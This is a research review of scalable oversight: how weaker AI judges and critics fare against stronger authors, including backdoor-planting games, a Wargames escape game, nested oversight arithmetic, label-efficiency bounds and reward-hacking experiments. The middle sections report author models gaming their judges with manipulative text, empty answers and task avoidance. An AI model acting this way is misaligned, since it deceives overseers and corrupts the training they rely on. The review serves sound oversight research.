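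Backdoor Code is more worrying, because general ability helped the author much more than the critic. Even so, the strongest authors barely managed a 50% success rate against the weakest critics. Surprisingly, stronger authors did better because more of their backdoors worked at all, but the working ones were no more likely to escape detection. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that critics missed more of the stronger authors' natural mistakes. As models get stronger, the flaws they plant on purpose may not become harder to find in the way that their unnoticed mistakes do.

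### Overseeing in several steps

A developer might avoid a large gap by dividing it into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted critic of a still stronger one, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the critics' chances of winning at each step.

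Let *D* be the total gap in general ability, *n* the number of steps, and *h* the critic's head start, meaning how many points higher it rates in the game than an author of equal general ability. In the simplest case, where both slopes are 1, each author is *D*/*n* points more able than its critic, and the chance that all steps succeed is

*p*(*n*) = 1 / (1 + 10ˣ)ⁿ, where *x* = (*D*/*n* − *h*) / 400

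Smaller steps raise each critic's chance of winning, but more steps mean more chances to fail. The formula gives these results for two invented cases:

| Number of steps | 400-point gap, no head start | 1,000-point gap, 600-point head start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 6% | 41% |
| 5 | 1% | 62% |

With a single step, the author is 400 points ahead of the critic in both games. Dividing the gap into more steps makes oversight less likely to succeed in the first game, because each critic is still the weaker player. In the second game, five steps leave each author only 200 points ahead of its critic. The critic's head start more than makes up for this, so it has a 91% chance of winning each step and a 62% chance of winning all five.

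Using several steps therefore helps only if the critic has an advantage over an author of similar ability. For Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the gap. For Backdoor Code, two steps were best at some gaps, but one was best at large gaps, where the author's steeper slope had eliminated the critic's initial advantage. The success rates at 400 points are already based on the best number of steps, so dividing the gap into more steps would not improve them.

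Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may affect one another, which could make errors compound or shrink. A larger assumption is that a model becomes trustworthy once its critic has won. Catching a model in one game of Mafia doesn't make that model a reliable critic, and a developer would still have to correct whatever the critic found.

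Even a reliable process can fail eventually if developers repeat it. If each round has a 1% chance of a permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding one falls below half after 69 rounds.

### What a single rating leaves out

In the Elo formula, two critics with the same rating have the same chance of beating any given author. A single rating therefore can't represent a critic that does worse against authors who share its misconceptions. General ability may also be a poor guide to oversight. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no detectable link between nine models' capability and how far they fell short as monitors, although a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

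The games also differ from ordinary review. Their authors follow instructions to deceive, whereas most errors a reviewer looks for are honest mistakes. Backdoor Code has no penalty for false alarms, which are a major problem in real review. The author wins only if its flawed program escapes suspicion, so a critic could win every time by flagging everything. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests, and many were obvious to people.

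In Wargames, a language model narrates the story and decides whether the AI escaped. Engels and colleagues tried stricter rules to make more capable AIs escape more often, but the results hardly changed. The game may measure how the narrator responds to a plan more than whether the plan would work.

### Correcting a biased judge with a few labels

A developer may care more about how often a new model is right than about catching each error. Experts can label a few hundred of its answers, while a judge can cheaply score thousands. But the judge's bias may differ from one model to the next, as it did in Fiedler's tests.

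Even a highly accurate judge can rank models wrongly. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, show that a judge that grades 95% of answers correctly could overrate one model by five points and underrate another by five, so without further assumptions its ranking is reliable only for models more than ten points apart. They also scored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using Llama-3-70B's answers as the key. Llama-3-70B answers 79% of the questions correctly, but using its answers badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

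A few labels can correct this if evaluators use them to measure the judge's bias. The method, called prediction-powered inference, calculates

estimate = (judge's average score on unlabeled answers) + (average of true score minus judge's score on labeled answers)

Suppose a judge approves 88% of a model's 10,000 answers. Experts label another 200 answers and find 144 (72%) correct, but the judge approves 172 (86%) of them. The judge overrates the model by 14 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the model is 88 − 14 = 74%.

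The evaluators can correct for a judge that is too lenient without knowing why it is, as long as they choose the labeled answers at random. In a simulated example from *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a judge that favored long answers rated a wordy writing assistant and a concise one equally. Correcting the scores with 15 labeled answers from each assistant put the concise one ahead by 1.4 points out of 25.

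*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares prediction-powered inference with the earlier correction based on the judge's error rates, and identifies conditions under which prediction-powered inference is more precise.

### Why the saving is at most a factor of two

The corrected estimate has two sources of random error. The first is the judge's average score, which becomes almost exact once the judge has scored enough answers. The second is the estimate of the judge's bias. Its error depends on the number of labels, so more judging can't reduce it.

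If the judge is poor, adding its verdicts could even make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. Dorner and colleagues therefore give the verdicts whatever weight minimizes the total error. With that weight and unlimited judging, the judge multiplies the value of each label by

1 / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the judge's score and the true score, both of which are 1 or 0 for each answer. Its square is the share of the variation in true scores that the judge's scores can account for, and evaluators need labels to account for the rest. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better, provided evaluators choose the answers to label at random and not in response to earlier results.

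The remaining question is how large *ρ*² can be. The table returns to the earlier example, in which an author writes 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and adds a fourth critic to the approving, lenient and strict ones. The fourth critic rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones.

| Critic | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *ρ*² | What 100 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
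| Approves everything | 0 | 10 | none | 100 labels |
| Lenient | 3 | 8 | 0.05 | 106 labels |
| Strict | 10 | 2 | 0.29 | 141 labels |
| Rejects all wrong answers | 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 180 labels |

The fourth critic makes 10 mistakes, the same number as the author, and they are distributed as favorably as possible. Even so, only half of the 20 answers it rejects are wrong, so labels are needed to tell which rejections are correct.

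In general, if the judge and the author both have accuracy *x*, the best case is again a judge whose mistakes are all false alarms. Then *ρ*² = (2*x* − 1) / (2*x*), and each label is worth 2*x* labels. This multiplier is 1.8 at 90% accuracy and 1.98 at 99%, and it approaches 2 but never reaches it. Dorner and colleagues also check the other ways of distributing the mistakes and the cases in which the judge is less accurate than the author, and find that none gives a larger *ρ*².

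A critic that approves everything is right exactly as often as the author, so this bound covers any judge that is at least 50% accurate but no more accurate than that critic. One example is the critic of feedback on student programs with rates of 96% and 25%, which by the formula would make 100 labels as useful as about 106. Over-endorsement thus reduces a judge's benefit here too, because the factor of two assumes a judge that catches every error.

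The limit rises gradually as the judge becomes better than the author. If the judge makes a fraction *ε* as many mistakes as the author, each label can be worth at most 2/*ε* labels used without the judge. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could therefore reduce the number of labels needed to a quarter at best. When the judge is weaker than the author, the limit can be far below two. For example, if the judge grades two-option questions by its own answers, and the author correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus others, each label is worth at most 1.125 labels.

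### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated how far an AI judge could reduce the number of labels needed to evaluate real models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. On MMLU, the largest possible reduction was often much less than a factor of two, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the author. It exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. In earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the reduction rarely exceeded a factor of 1.5.

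In the simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, using a judge made expert labels worth about 1.6 times as much on average when *ρ*² was 0.4. At 0.2, the least favorable case gained only 6%, which may not justify setting up a judge. When the judge scores a limited number of answers, the gain is slightly smaller than the formula for unlimited judging gives. For example, if the judge scores 1,000 answers, experts label 50 of them, and *ρ*² is 0.4, the 50 labels are worth 50 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.95), or about 81 labels without a judge.

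Adding judges helps little if their errors are correlated. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested a panel of 32 models on three language reasoning tasks and found that, by one measure, it was worth only about two independent votes.

Finer scores help a little, because a probability conveys more than a yes or no. When Dorner and colleagues had Llama-3.1-405B score MMLU answers by the probability it gave them, labels became more valuable for every author. The factor slightly exceeded two for Llama-3-70B, which was five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. They also prove that prediction-powered inference has the same limit with such scores if the judge is no more accurate than the author after evaluators adjust its probabilities to match how often answers are right.

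The bound doesn't apply to work that is much easier to check than to produce. It depends on how the judge's accuracy at judging compares with the author's accuracy at the task, so it doesn't limit a proof checker. It might not limit a model trained specifically to judge either, if enough labeled examples exist.

Dorner and colleagues also looked at each subject in a test separately, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger in some fields. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor still stayed below two in all 57 MMLU subjects.

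### What the two models predict about training

Neither model describes what happens when a critic's verdicts are used to train the author. Engels and colleagues matched finished models against each other without training them. During training, an author gets thousands of attempts to satisfy the same critic, so it may become much better at getting past that critic without becoming more capable in general. This would appear as a rise in the author's game rating, but the Elo formula can't be used to predict how fast the rating will rise. Wang set out to test a natural extension of these models, that a critic fails sooner the further ahead the author is.

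The correction that Dorner and colleagues study fixes a model's average score but not the judge's errors on individual answers. Subtracting 14 points from every score would not change which answers score above average, so the author would still be rewarded for wrong answers that the judge scores highly.

Evaluators can still use the correction to tell whether the author is really improving, if they apply it at intervals during training. But the judge's bias may change as the author learns what the judge approves of. Labels from the start of training would then give a misleading correction, so evaluators need new labels for each version of the author they check. A judge that is no more accurate than the author can reduce the number of labels needed each time by at most half, according to the factor-of-two bound.

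## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy its critic?

At first, the model often gets better at its task. If training continues against the same judge, the model's scores usually keep rising while its work stops improving or gets worse. This is judge exploitation, often called reward hacking. A stronger judge usually delays it or makes it less severe. So far, the judge's own skill seems to matter more than how much more skilled it is than the author, but few experiments have tested judges much weaker than the author.

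### How an occasional mistake becomes a target

An author can exploit its judge without knowing anything about it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that training rewards an error the judge accepts just as it rewards a correct answer. The error therefore becomes more common, which gives the judge more chances to accept it.

Suppose the author writes eight answers to a problem and the judge accepts a share *q* of them. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, the push towards each accepted answer is then

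√(7(1 − *q*) / (8*q*))

If the judge accepts six of the eight answers, each accepted answer gets a push of 0.54. If it accepts only one, that answer gets 2.47, more than four times as much. On a hard problem, the author may write no right answers, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts can get the largest possible push.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's weaknesses an author would exploit first. They studied 14 kinds of empty answer, which contain no solution but which some judges accept even when shown the correct answer. They made the prediction before training by multiplying how often the author wrote each kind by how often the judge accepted it. The author almost never wrote such answers on its own, so they first taught it to write some of each kind.

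In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the author first exploited the kind of answer with the highest product of the judge's acceptance rate and the author's initial frequency of writing it. The acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first kind exploited in only six. In one follow-up test, a kind that the judge accepted 61% of the time spread sooner than one it accepted 90% of the time, because the author initially wrote the first kind at least 3.6 times as often. The kind that the judge accepts more often can still take over later, as it did in three of four such runs.

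Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the author had solved once or twice in eight attempts. This fits the formula. One judge accepted almost none of the empty answers, and no author exploited it. Authors also don't learn to exploit every weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with eight artificial biases in the judge. Authors began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two.

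Most exploitation involves ordinary-looking mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained author models on school mathematics in a setting that kept their accuracy low. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from about 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Nothing similar happened when the reward came from comparing answers with the correct one.

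Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure how the damage depends on the judge's size. They trained author models against small reward models, which acted as judges, and treated a larger reward model's score as the true score. The true score rose, peaked and then fell, and the peak was higher with larger judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term "overoptimization" for the falling part of this curve, where the work gets worse as the judge's reward increases.

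### A weaker judge in mathematics

Kenton and colleagues studied the case that matters most for overseeing new models, in which the author becomes more capable than its judge. The author was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The author solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem and the written solution, but not the author's private reasoning or the correct answer. The reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favored the author. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

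With the judge alone, the reward kept rising. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. The author increasingly added text meant to influence the verdict that did nothing to solve the problem. When training was 30% complete, one such tactic appeared in about 90% of its answers. The judge's reviews became more superficial and shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

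A developer who didn't have the right answers would have seen only the rising reward. In their summary of the research, Kenton and colleagues say the same thing happened in every setup where they trained an author directly on a judge's verdicts. They suspect that strong enough training will exploit any fixed judge, however intelligent, unless something else prevents it.

A weaker judge failed faster. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself.

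Exploitation of the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. An author trained on the true answers earned much more reward on its training problems than on new ones, but the difference was much smaller for an author trained on the judge's verdicts. This may be because a trick that exploits the judge works on almost any question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some.

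Two changes that might have made judging easier backfired. When the judge chose the better of two solutions instead of grading one, the author exploited the judge faster. When the author had to write its solution in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster.

### Adding an opponent

In debate training, a critic as capable as the author helps the judge. The critic reads the solution and argues that it is wrong before the judge decides. If the author's reward is *r*, the critic's is 1 − *r*. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles. After training, only the first solution matters, so the critic is no longer needed.

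| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with an opposing critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, a small gain. This is about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between using the judge alone and using the true answers, but the 45% is uncertain because only one run used the true answers.

More usefully, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable. Some of the delay may come from slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and devoted only about half of each batch to solutions.

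The critic learned to exploit the judge too. It pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphatic language. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting them. With no length limit on its critiques, the critic won almost every debate and the author's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

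The critic has an advantage partly because it sees the solution before it writes its objection. Letting the author reply made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped the weakened one. With the reply, an author trained on the weakened judge's verdicts was nearly as accurate as one trained on the normal judge's verdicts with a critique alone.

The critic also had to train along with the author. In preliminary tests, a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. (Critics that advise a judge without any training are a separate case.)

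Another experiment suggests that the judge limited what the critic could achieve. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it was trained on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. A critic can evidently recognize that a solution is wrong and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge but never changed the author, so their study doesn't show whether the damage depends on the capability gap or on the judge's own skill. The gap was also modest, since the judge's own solve rate was about eight points below the author's best result with debate.

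### A direct test of the gap

Wang paired two small author models with eight judges in 12 combinations, and measured exploitation by how far each judge's detection rate fell as a fraction of its initial value. For example, a judge that rejects 80% of wrong answers at first and only 20% later has lost three quarters of its initial detection rate.

Wang planned two comparisons in advance, the one outlined earlier and a second like it. In each, the judge with the larger lead over its author (in log-odds, as before) was the less skilled of the two judges:

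| Comparison | Author | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until half of detection was lost | Loss in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 82% |
| 1 | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 41% |
| 2 | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 98% |
| 2 | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 65% |

Contrary to the gap account, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner in both comparisons and lost more of its detection rate.

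Across all 12 pairings, the final loss correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so pairings with more accurate judges tended to have smaller losses. The correlation with the judge's lead was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon exploitation began.

Even so, the data can't formally distinguish the two accounts. For any one author, the lead is the judge's AUC on a log-odds scale minus a constant, so both measures rank that author's judges in the same order. Only differences between the two authors can distinguish the accounts, and two authors are too few. The interval for the difference between the two correlations ran from −0.95 to 0.00.

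The planned comparisons have another weakness. In both, the judge that failed sooner was paired with the weaker author. A weaker author writes fewer correct answers, so wrong answers that the judge accepts make up more of its reward. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on problems that were hard for the author, so the 0.5B author might have exploited any judge sooner than a stronger author would.

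Comparing the two authors under the same judge avoids some of this difficulty, and the results are mixed. The 3B judge lost 30% of its detection rate after 17 steps with the smaller author and after 23 with the larger one, the opposite of what the gap account predicts. The 7B judge lost 30% after about the same number of steps with both. It lost 50% sooner with the larger author, which fits the gap account, but its losses leveled off just below 50%, so small fluctuations could determine when a run reached that point.

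Most of the exploited errors were ordinary mistakes in fluent solutions. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which added 5 + 8 + 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Training a model to satisfy a judge didn't clearly improve its accuracy in any pairing. It did serious harm with the weakest judges, where one author's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

Most importantly, Wang's study hardly tests judges that are weaker than the author. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the author. The exception, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than the author but about as capable, and came from a newer model family. It took 18 steps to lose 30% of its detection rate, compared with 17 steps for a judge of the author's size. Both judges ended up accepting almost every wrong answer, so a capability gap could hardly have made the final loss of detection worse.

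The author models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, the problems were school mathematics, and the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. The capability gap might still have an effect when an author is clearly more capable than its judge, as a new frontier model might be.

### Larger authors under the same judge

Two other studies varied the author while keeping the judge fixed, though they measured the capability gap only by model size. Gao and colleagues trained authors with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward models, one of which had only 12 million parameters. The true scores of both authors peaked at almost the same distance from where they had started, and the judge overrated both by about the same amount, although the researchers had expected the larger author to exploit the judge much faster. The larger author gained less from training because it was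 better to begin with.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern on medical questions. Their judges checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular risk. At regular intervals, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that a judge had just begun to mark as met were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models.

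With GPT-4o-mini as the judge and a 7-billion-parameter author, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With authors of 14 and 32 billion parameters, it started at about the same level and rose by about 25 points. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The choice of judge therefore made a large difference, but making the author more than four times as large had almost no effect. Each combination had only one training run, so the experiment could have missed small effects of author size.

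A skilled judge can still do harm if its criteria are incomplete. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three frontier models preferred the trained author on 85.8% of the prompts when they graded by the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalized false or irrelevant statements, so the author learned to write longer answers with more errors. Neither the gap account nor the judge account explains this problem, because the judge applied its instructions fairly accurately.

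### More accurate judges that train worse authors

Malik and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy doesn't guarantee successful training, and sometimes the more accurate judge is the worse choice. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge trained to check mathematics with the original model it was trained from. The trained judge was 97.9% accurate on the author's ordinary answers, and the original was 93.3% accurate. But on hard problems, authors exploited the trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The trained judge accepted each of two kinds of empty answer on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Authors rarely write such answers before training, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the weakness.

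*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found a similar reversal in creative writing. The author wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose between them, and training made the author more likely to write stories like the chosen one. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and the authors 0.6 to 8 billion. The researchers measured true quality by training a 32-billion-parameter judge on readers' votes for stories on Reddit and converting its choices into Elo ratings.

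Training with a larger judge produced a better author, even when the judge was already larger than the author. With judges that answered without reasoning, the stories of a 4-billion-parameter author reached a peak average of 1467 points with a 4B judge, 1513 with an 8B judge and 1630 with a 14B judge. Given the 163-point difference, the author trained with the 14B judge would be expected to win about 72% of comparisons with the one trained with the 4B judge.

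Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than answer-only judges at every size when comparing human-written stories. Yet the answer-only judge trained the better author in seven of eight matched settings, and its peak advantage averaged 126 points across all eight. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better author than a later version with 82.3%.

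The reasoning judges also provide the best evidence for the gap account. With a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest authors were still near their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4B author peaked at around step 320. The 8B author reached the highest peak, but did so at around step 130 and then declined. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger authors may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though they didn't test this explanation.

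The measure of quality is itself an AI judge, which the author models may have learned to satisfy. In one setting, 94% of the best author model's stories began with the same line. A different AI judge compared stories by author models from the two kinds of training and preferred those by models trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, almost an even split.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges of up to 14 billion parameters to score answers to general requests as GPT-OSS-120B would, then used GPT-OSS-120B's own scores to measure the quality of the author models' answers. Author models exploited judges of every size that scored without reasoning, though larger judges took longer to exploit and GPT-OSS-120B's scores peaked higher. With reasoning judges, those scores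 kept rising.

When Liu and colleagues read the most successful author's answers, they found that it was also exploiting GPT-OSS-120B. It consistently avoided the task and used several kinds of manipulation to persuade judges to give it a high score. Warning against this in the judge's instructions did not stop it. Evidently, an author can exploit a judge that is much more capable than itself. This author had only 8 billion parameters and was trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge, but in a public creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1, it beat the comparison model 89.6% of the time, a higher score than Gemini 2.5's.

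Reasoning may have helped in one study and hurt in the other because the two teams trained their judges differently. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, while Raychev and colleagues' judges learned only by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts. When Liu and colleagues left out the imitation step, authors exploited the reasoning judges as they had the non-reasoning judges. This weakness barely showed in the 4B judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, which was 85.1 out of a perfect 100 without the imitation step and 85.9 with it.

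The two studies also used different models to measure quality. GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it gives a score, while the 32B judge in the study by Raychev and colleagues does not. In both studies, the authors that scored highest had mostly trained with judges that resembled the model measuring quality. Some of their success may therefore come from weaknesses that their training judges shared with that model.

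### Where the studies agree and why they differ

| Study | Task | Was any judge weaker than its author? | Measure of true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | General requests | Much smaller | Larger reward model |
| Kenton and colleagues | Competition mathematics | Yes, after early training | Known answers |
| Wang | School mathematics | Smaller in one pairing, about equally able | Known answers |
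| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medicine and science | Not clear | Three frontier models |
| Raychev and colleagues | Creative writing | Smaller in some pairings | 32B judge trained on readers' votes |
| Liu and colleagues | General requests | Smaller in some pairings | GPT-OSS-120B |

In all six studies, larger or stronger judges generally lasted longer or trained better authors, with exceptions such as a 14B reasoning judge that did slightly worse than an 8B one in the creative-writing study. The studies also show that a rising reward is not evidence of rising quality.

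The two experiments differ on whether the author improves before it starts exploiting the critic. Accuracy rose at first in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, but in Wang's it either hardly changed or fell. The author models in Wang's experiment may have had little to gain from such short training. Even with the true answers as the reward, the larger model's accuracy rose by only about five points, and the smaller model showed no clear improvement.

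The studies also differ on whether an accurate judge is safe to train against. In Wang's study, accuracy was a useful predictor because the author models exploited ordinary mistakes, which were already common in the answers used to test the judges. In Lyu and colleagues' study, the author models exploited answers that were almost absent from the accuracy test, and Raychev and colleagues tested their judges on stories written by people, not by the author model. A judge's accuracy therefore seems to be informative only if the test contains the kinds of error that the author model will make later in training.

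The disagreement about author size matters most for the gap account. Gao and colleagues found that larger authors exploited a judge about as much as smaller ones, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same. Raychev and colleagues, however, saw larger authors peak earlier. Different measurements may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues measured how far the author had moved from its starting point, and a larger author might cover the same distance in fewer steps.

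The type of judge probably matters more. The early peaks appeared with reasoning judges, whereas with an answer-only judge of the same size, the 8B author was still near its best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues' reward models and GPT-4o-mini aren't reasoning models either. The gap could therefore matter for reasoning judges even if it matters little for simpler ones. To find out, researchers would have to train weaker and stronger authors against the same reasoning judges, on problems with known answers.

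## What helps when the critic is the weaker party?

A weak judge can become much more accurate with advice from a stronger critic, if that critic is better at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. Adding more critics helps less than it would if they found errors independently, because they tend to notice the same ones. Narrowing a critic's task works when the critic has the right skill and is required to do the narrower task, but suggestions and reminders change little. These remedies are unnecessary where a program can check the work, as with computer-checked proofs.

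### Advice from a stronger critic

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a strong critic can help a weak judge assess a strong author's answers. In each of their five pairings, the same model wrote the answers and played the critic. The critic told the judge whether it agreed with an answer and why. For comparison, the judge assessed the same answers after reading only the author's defense of them.

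The judge always saw the whole problem, so the critic could help only by making the answer easier to check. In many earlier debate experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, so they could help just by quoting from it.

The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's average score for right and wrong answers, and how often the judge did some checking of its own before reaching a correct verdict.

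| Author and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
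| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given simpler instructions, so the successful pairings gained between 7 and 16 points.

The critic reduced whichever kind of error the judge was prone to. Compared with seeing only the answer, reading a single critique lowered the rate at which Qwen3.5-35B accepted wrong answers by 35 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right answers, and the critique raised its acceptance rate for those by 33 points.

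Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for such gains. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The critic was better in the three successful pairings, and the judge's score with the critic's help came within three points of the critic's own score. In the other two pairings, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had little to gain from the critic's help.

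The other condition is that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. If a critic objects that a program fails when its input is empty, for example, the judge must trace what the program does with an empty input rather than only note the concern. In the two unsuccessful pairings, judges checked less once a critic was involved. gpt-oss-20B checked in 67% of the cases reviewed when it was given only the answer, but in 16% when it was also given one critique.

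The capability gap, at least as measured by solve rates, doesn't predict which pairings benefit. Qwen3.5-122B solved 8.5 percentage points more of the problems than its judge did, and gpt-oss-120B solved 8.7 points more than its judge, but only the Qwen pairing gained. A developer would therefore have to test the critic and the judge on answers known to be right or wrong.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the two unsuccessful ones, so the experiment can't show what happens when only one holds. It could also have missed gains of up to about three to five points in the unsuccessful pairings.

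A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. In the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether or not the author and critic kept arguing. Once a judge has a specific objection that it can check, further argument rarely changes its verdict. This may not hold in training, where letting the author reply helped a weakened judge. More text from the author's side did not make up for the lack of a critique. When two authors each defended their own answer, one judge did no better than with a single author and another did worse.

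Using a better judge is an alternative to adding a critic. Elasky and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-35B as the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model already used as both author and critic. The judge's score without a critic rose from 69 to 81, while its score with a critic stayed at about 83, so the critic's contribution shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. The weak judge with a critic did slightly better than the strong judge without one.

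### Adding more reviewers

The average reviewer in the BMJ's planted-error trial found 29% of the major errors in the first paper. If each reviewer has the same chance *p* of finding any error, independently of the others, then *n* reviewers together find a share

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

of the errors. With *p* at 29%, three reviewers would find 64%.

This assumes that all errors are equally visible. Suppose instead that a third of the errors are obvious, so that 70% of reviewers find each one, and the rest are subtle, so that 8% do. The average reviewer still finds 29%, but additional reviewers now add much less:

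| Number of reviewers | Errors found if all are equally visible | Errors found if a third are obvious and the rest subtle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 2 | 49% | 41% |
| 3 | 64% | 47% |
| 5 | 82% | 56% |
| 10 | 97% | 71% |

In the second case, extra reviewers mostly find the obvious errors again. Two reviewers give a 90% chance of catching an obvious error, but a subtle one would take 28.

Real errors do seem to differ in this way. The BMJ's reviewers noticed the biased randomization far more often than the average error. Reviewers' comments on ordinary papers suggest the same. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared reviews of 3,096 papers from Nature journals and 1,709 from the machine learning conference ICLR. Two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped on about 29% of their points at the journals and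 35% at the conference.

The more human reviewers had made a point about a Nature paper, the more likely GPT-4 was to make it too. GPT-4 raised 11% of the points that one reviewer had made, 21% of those that two had made, and 32% of those that three or more had made. This suggests that some flaws are easier to notice than others, for both GPT-4 and human reviewers. Part of the trend could also arise because very general comments are easier to match with one another.

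The overlap also depended on the paper's quality. At ICLR, two human reviewers overlapped on about 24% of their points for the best accepted papers and 44% for rejected ones. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because rejected papers have more apparent flaws. If so, a second reviewer of a bad paper will often confirm what the first found, which may help an editor decide but gives the author fewer new corrections.

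### Adding AI reviewers

AI reviewers repeat one another more than human reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the published human reviews of 82 papers in Nature-family journals with reviews by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They broke each review into separate criticisms and used another model to identify those that made the same point about the same part of the paper.

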